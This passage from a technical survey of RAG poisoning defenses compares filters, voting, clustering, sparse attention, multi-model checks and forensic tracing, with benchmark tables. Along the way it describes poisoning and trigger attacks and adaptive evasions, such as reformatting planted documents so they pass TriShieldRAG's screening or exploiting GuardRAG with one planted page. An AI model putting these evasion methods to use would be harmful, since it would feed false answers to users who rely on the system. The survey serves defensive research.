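Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested two perplexity thresholds in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. One was higher than the perplexity of every text in a sample of 1,000 clean texts, and the other was higher than that of 90% of them. On Natural Questions, neither threshold caught any poisoned text from either version of PoisonedRAG or from a separate attack that plants instructions.

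Another check flags the unusually long vectors that HotFlip tends to produce, but it misses documents that simply copy the user's question, because their vectors are not unusually long.

In RAG Security Bench, neither check changed the success rate of any of the 13 attacks on Natural Questions by more than 4 percentage points. That includes BadRAG, whose passages come from a token search and should be easy to spot. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the variety of texts in a large corpus, which makes it hard to find a threshold that separates clean documents from poisoned ones. A company's manuals, all written in a similar style, might allow a stricter threshold.

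A third check measures how rare a document's vocabulary is. Thornton scored each document by the average inverse document frequency of its words and compared this method with three others. The table gives each method's best F1, which combines the share of flagged documents that were poisoned with the share of poisoned documents that were flagged.

| What the method measures | Wikipedia text | Security text |
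|---|---|---|
| Rare vocabulary | 0.400 | 0.010 |
| Distance from the corpus's average vector | 0.182 | 0.014 |
| Documents that often appear together in results | 0.182 | 0.003 |
| Retrieval for sensitive and for ordinary queries | 0.632 | 0.171 |

The vocabulary check works only where the attacker's subject is unusual for the corpus. Words such as "bypass" and "injection" are rare in an encyclopedia but common in a security forum, and a page about hotel limits would not stand out in a company wiki.

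The figures for rare vocabulary on security text contradict each other. Another of Thornton's tables reports that the check found 66.7% of the poisoned documents, with 68 false alarms. Even with only three poisoned documents, the fewest that could give 66.7%, the F1 would be about 0.055, more than five times the best F1 reported.

### Sensitive and ordinary queries

The last method in the table is the most relevant to dormancy, because it measures when the retriever returns a document instead of what the document contains. Thornton calls it the query pattern differential:

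$$\text{QPD}(d)=\frac{f_s(d)}{f_s(d)+f_o(d)}$$

Here f_s is how often the retriever returns document d for a list of sensitive queries, and f_o is how often it returns d for ordinary ones. Suppose the retriever returns the planted Lisbon page for four sensitive queries and no ordinary ones, and the travel policy for six sensitive queries and 18 ordinary ones. The planted page scores 1 and the policy scores 0.25. But the method finds specialised documents, most of which are legitimate. For example, a legitimate page on password resets that the retriever returns only for questions about passwords also scores 1.

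At a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.01% of clean documents, it found 66.7% of the poisoned documents in the Wikipedia text and 16.7% in the security text. Thornton puts the workload at 9.7 and 6.8 alerts a day, but these numbers are exactly 0.01% of the documents in each collection. They therefore appear to count false alarms from one scan of the whole corpus, which need not happen daily.

The better result, on Wikipedia, is weak evidence about dormant documents because none of Thornton's attacks there stayed dormant. The security collection is a closer test, since six of its nine pilot attacks stayed dormant, and the F1 there was only 0.171.

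The method also needs a list of sensitive queries, which brings back the problem of guessing the target. If neither list contains a query that retrieves the planted document, both counts are zero and the document has no score. Thornton describes watching for a sudden rise in how often the retriever returns a previously dormant document, which needs no list. Thornton did not test this alternative because it requires records from a system in long-term use. A new office or a change in tax law would cause the same rise for honest pages, and by the time a planted page shows one, users are already receiving it.

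### Voting on isolated documents

A hybrid retriever or extra correct texts can keep some poisoned documents out of the results. Other defenses are meant to limit how the poisoned documents that are still retrieved affect the answer.

RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, has the generator answer the question separately from each retrieved document. It then builds the final answer from the keywords that appear most often across those answers. A planted document, however persuasive, can corrupt only the individual answer generated from it.

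This isolation makes it possible to certify some answers, meaning to prove that no attack of a limited size can change them. In a simplified version with one vote per document, suppose the attacker controls m of the retrieved documents. Among the clean ones, v_r support the right answer and v_w support the most popular wrong one. The right answer is certain to win if

$$v_r>v_w+m$$

If three of five documents support the right limit and two are planted, the right limit wins the vote three to two, whatever the planted documents contain. This guarantee applies to one question at a time and depends on how many clean documents agree. Most Natural Questions targets in RAG Security Bench had only one supporting text among the top five, so the correct answer could not outvote even one planted document.

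### The benchmark's defense results

Zhang and colleagues tested RobustRAG alongside several other methods. InstructRAG tells the generator to explain how the retrieved texts support its answer, and to use its own knowledge if the texts seem useless or harmful. AstuteRAG has the generator write down its own knowledge about the question, then merge this with the retrieved texts. TrustRAG clusters the retrieved texts, discards those that look like an attack, and has the generator answer from the remaining texts and its own knowledge.

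The table gives the attack success rate followed by the accuracy on Natural Questions.

| Attack | No defense | InstructRAG | AstuteRAG | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% / 27% | 57% / 39% | 58% / 39% | 31% / 43% | 5% / 68% |
| Prompt injection, black-box | 94% / 2% | 41% / 54% | 42% / 42% | 28% / 39% | 3% / 72% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 89% / 6% | 53% / 46% | 59% / 35% | 25% / 43% | 3% / 70% |
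| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% / 4% | 62% / 37% | 69% / 23% | 26% / 46% | 4% / 70% |
| Blocker written by a model | 87% / 13% | 0% / 78% | 1% / 73% | 11% / 78% | 1% / 74% |
| AgentPoison | 99% / 1% | 4% / 71% | 8% / 67% | 49% / 40% | 2% / 67% |
| BadRAG | 35% / 65% | 15% / 84% | 1% / 90% | 30% / 67% | 1% / 80% |
| Phantom | 0% / 99% | 0% / 98% | 0% / 95% | 14% / 84% | 0% / 82% |

TrustRAG is the best at stopping attacks. It held the success rate of each of the seven attacks that promote a chosen wrong answer to between 3 and 6%, and the system still answered 68 to 72% of questions correctly. With no defense and no attack, the system answered 82% of those questions correctly.

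In the Phantom row, TrustRAG lowered accuracy from 99% to 82% even though none of Phantom's texts were retrieved. Zhang and colleagues found in TrustRAG's logs that it often discarded all five retrieved texts even when all were clean. The generator then had to answer from memory, which would not work for questions about a company's internal rules.

InstructRAG and AstuteRAG nearly eliminated the refusals caused by the blocker but often failed against false answers. A generator that can answer without the retrieved text can do so instead of refusing, but choosing the right answer is harder when a retrieved text contradicts its own.

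Voting alone cannot explain RobustRAG's results, because PoisonedRAG's texts filled nearly all five retrieval slots and a simple vote would have favoured the attacker almost every time. The generator probably drew on its own knowledge when answering. In the Phantom test, RobustRAG also raised the refusal rate from 0% to 14% even when no planted text was retrieved.

The benchmark also included a test of rewording the user's question before searching. Rewording barely affected attacks on single questions but cut AgentPoison's success rate from 99% to 48%, presumably because it damaged the trigger string. Some of the remaining 48% may be ordinary refusals, since rewording also raised the refusal rate in the Phantom test to 30%.

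The benchmark's trigger attacks are all designed to cause refusals, so the results don't show whether any of these defenses would stop a triggered document that gives a false answer. False answers were the harder case for InstructRAG and AstuteRAG.

### Keeping documents apart inside the model

Running the generator once per document is slow, and the separate answers make it harder to combine facts from several documents. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) instead separates the documents within a single run. A language model normally processes each token using all the earlier ones, so a planted document near the start of the prompt can change how the model represents the legitimate documents after it. Under sparse attention, a token in one retrieved document can use earlier tokens from the same document and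 from the instructions, but not from other documents. Tokens in the question and the answer can still use all earlier tokens.

The team tested this by placing texts made with PoisonedRAG's method directly among the retrieved documents. The table shows attack success on HotpotQA and Natural Questions with a Llama model and ten documents. RAGDefender, an earlier filter, looks for planted documents by their similarity to one another.

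| Defense | One planted | Two planted | Three planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% / 36% | 77% / 47% | 82% / 55% |
| RAGDefender | 25% / 18% | 28% / 19% | 38% / 20% |
| Sparse attention | 28% / 10% | 50% / 24% | 67% / 43% |
| Both | 14% / 6% | 19% / 12% | 26% / 14% |

Sparse attention helps most when there is only one planted document, which is the most likely case when the attacker is careful. On HotpotQA, with five documents instead of ten, attacks using a single planted text succeeded 68% of the time with no defense, 70% with RAGDefender, and 41% with sparse attention.

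Accuracy improved much less than one would expect from these figures. With five documents and one planted, it rose from 15% to 23% on HotpotQA and from 33% to 37% on Natural Questions. Dekel and colleagues explain that the system sometimes gives a different wrong answer instead of the attacker's.

The method also lowers accuracy when there is no attack, although a short round of fine-tuning restored it. The operator must be able to change how the model handles attention, so the method cannot be used with models available only through a company's interface.

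### Removing a suspicious group

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and examines the retrieved documents as a group, because texts written to support the same false answer tend to resemble one another closely. The method retrieves ten documents instead of five, removes near-duplicates, and groups the rest by the distance between their vectors.

GuardRAG sets the cut-off distance for grouping documents separately for each query. It finds the distance from each document to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances, and places the cut-off in the middle of the largest gap. In one of the paper's examples, five planted texts each had a neighbour within 0.36, and the next distance was 0.61. The cut-off was 0.49, so the planted texts formed their own group.

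Each group C of three or more documents then gets a suspicion score:

$$S(C)=\cos(q,\mu)\cdot\log(|C|+1)\cdot\frac{1}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

μ is the centre of the group, σ is the average distance of its members from that centre, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The score is high for a large, tight group that closely matches the question. GuardRAG removes the highest-scoring group and passes the rest to the generator.

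Against GuardRAG, black-box PoisonedRAG with five planted texts per question succeeded on 4.0% of questions in HotpotQA, 0.8% in Natural Questions and 8.0% in MS MARCO, averaged across six generators. An attacker who split the five texts into two differently worded groups succeeded only 6% of the time on HotpotQA. An attacker who could test texts against GuardRAG and choose the least similar ones succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 77% against an undefended system.

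Legitimate documents can also form a tight group. When Jiao and colleagues added reworded versions of correct passages to a clean system, GuardRAG removed an average of 3.6 documents per query, and accuracy was 72%, compared with 90% on the original corpus. For a question about which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in, GuardRAG removed five planted texts and four legitimate ones, leaving only an advertisement for apartments. The generator still gave the right answer, probably from its training data.

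An attacker could exploit this weakness with a single planted document. Suppose three correct pages give the Lisbon limit in similar words and one planted page, worded differently, gives a false limit. The correct pages form the only group large enough to remove, so GuardRAG could delete the right answer and keep the false one. Jiao and colleagues did not test this mixture, though they acknowledge that the method is less effective when there are few poisoned documents. Methods that remove groups also reduce the protection that extra correct texts provide. TrustRAG's accuracy fell especially sharply on the benchmark's expanded corpora.

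### Several defenses at once

TriShieldRAG tries to build a strong defense from three weak checks. The first screens documents as they enter the corpus, the second ranks retrieved documents by how trustworthy they seem, and the third compares the answers of three language models from different companies. Together they lowered the attack success rate of PoisonedRAG's original texts from 79% to 1% in the full Natural Questions corpus.

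Mohanty and colleagues then tested an attacker who adapted to the defense. The attacker left out the copied question, added a plausible title, and kept the false passage unchanged. All 500 altered documents passed the first check, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% against a system with no defense. On HotpotQA, it succeeded 85% of the time with the defense and 86% without it. The attacker needed no access to the retriever and ran no optimisation, so a reader of the paper could do the same.

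The second and third checks failed together because both depended on the same retrieved texts. When nearly all of those texts were poisoned, the three models' agreement score reached 0.96 while the attack succeeded almost 99% of the time. Votes from different models are not independent if the models all read the same documents. RobustRAG's votes are more independent because each comes from a different document.

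The team had expected the later checks to work as long as planted texts made up less than half of the results, but the measured limit on Natural Questions was 21%. The attack succeeded on 13% of the questions when one in five results was planted, just under that limit, and on 42% when two in five were.

### When no other page covers the subject

Benchmark questions usually have at least one unpoisoned text that answers them, but in a company wiki, a planted page may be the only one that gives a hotel limit for Lisbon. The table shows how each defense would handle that case and whether the tests above included trigger attacks. The last column is inferred from how each method works, because none of the tests isolated this situation.

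| Defense | Tested on trigger attacks? | Planted page is the only one on its subject |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity and vector length | Yes | Result doesn't change, since each document is judged alone |
| Sensitive and ordinary queries | No | Scores the same as an honest specialised page |
| RobustRAG | Yes, for refusals only | The planted page supplies the only answer |
| TrustRAG | Yes, for refusals only | The generator has no knowledge to check the claim against |
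| Sparse attention | No | There is no honest answer to protect |
| GuardRAG | No | One page is too small a group to remove |
| TriShieldRAG | No | All three models read the same false claim |

A system could refuse to answer unless two independent documents agree. That would stop an attack that relies on a single planted page, but the attacker could plant a second one. The system would also withhold every true fact that appears on only one page, which in a company wiki may be most of them.

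### From a bad answer to its source

A poisoned document is much easier to find after someone notices a wrong answer, because the operator then has a query that activates it. RAGForensics starts from a user's report of the question and the wrong answer. It runs the query again and uses a language model to judge whether each retrieved text promotes the reported answer. It sets aside the texts that do, retrieves replacements, and repeats these steps until it has as many apparently clean texts as the system normally uses.

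On three datasets, the method correctly classified 97.4 to 99.6% of texts. It wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the clean texts and missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned ones. It still worked well when the attacker planted 40 texts for a question, and when poisoned texts included the correct answer or were falsely presented as supporting it. To check whether poisoning caused the error, the operator can remove the flagged texts and ask the question again. If the generator gives the same wrong answer, it probably learned that answer in training.

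The tests used only attacks on single questions. Tracing from a user's report should also work for a word-triggered document, since the user's question contains the trigger. If the trigger was in a borrowed template or an earlier message, the operator needs that text as well as the question. Zhang and colleagues also note that the method cannot trace attacks that aim for any wrong answer, because the reported answer then gives too little information about which text caused it.

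The method judges texts by whether they support the reported answer, even if that answer is correct. Someone who reported the correct hotel limit as an error could therefore get the genuine travel policy flagged. A person should read each flagged page before deleting it.

Deleting a whole page can also remove useful information if only one sentence is false. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) looks for the exact passage responsible for a bad answer. The system keeps a record of every answer, including the retrieved text used in the prompt. When someone flags an answer, the method hides a suspicious passage, runs the generator again on the same record, and checks whether the bad answer disappears. This can fail if two planted pages make the same claim, because hiding one leaves the other in place. Cui and Liu acknowledge that responsibility is harder to assign when several passages jointly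 support an answer.

Tracing requires someone to notice that something is wrong. An employee who exceeds the real hotel limit will find out when finance rejects the claim, but one who gets a refusal or a slightly slanted product summary may never report it. Mohanty and colleagues also point out that a cached answer can remain after the document that caused it is gone.

### Control over who can write

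Dormancy hides a document from people who test the system with queries, but not from a reviewer who reads it before it enters the corpus. The reviewer's workload also depends on the number of edits, not the number of possible questions. A wiki with 30 edits a day has about 11,000 a year, and the reviewer needs to read each one only once. The reviewer still has to know, or look up, whether the hotel limit is right.

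Many systems lack such a step by default. Mohanty and colleagues note that FAISS, a software library for vector search, does not handle document ownership or write permissions, so the software around it has to supply both. Full vector databases often let many users add documents at the same time, so the attacker may have a valid account.

Provenance, a record of who supplied each text and when, allows further controls. For example, the operator can limit searches about expenses to pages from the finance department. A planted page from another account then cannot reach the generator, however well it matches the question. The record has to stay attached to each chunk when the software splits a page, or a paragraph added by an outsider could pass as part of an official page.

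A provenance record also helps after an attack. Once the operator has traced one bad answer to a document, they can look up everything else the same account added. This can uncover planted documents that are still dormant. Tracing from answers misses these because no one has yet asked the questions that activate them.

A trusted source can still supply false text. Mohanty and colleagues describe an attack in which an insider changes a tax deduction in an official document from $15,000 to $15,500. The edit barely moves the document's vector (the cosine similarity stays above 0.999), so a check based on vectors would miss it. A defense called RAGShield extracts the numbers and checks them against other sources and the dates when official changes are due.

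The operator of an assistant that searches the open web has much less control, because they can choose which sites to trust but not who writes on them. A list of trusted sites might well include the government and university websites that the support scammers hacked.
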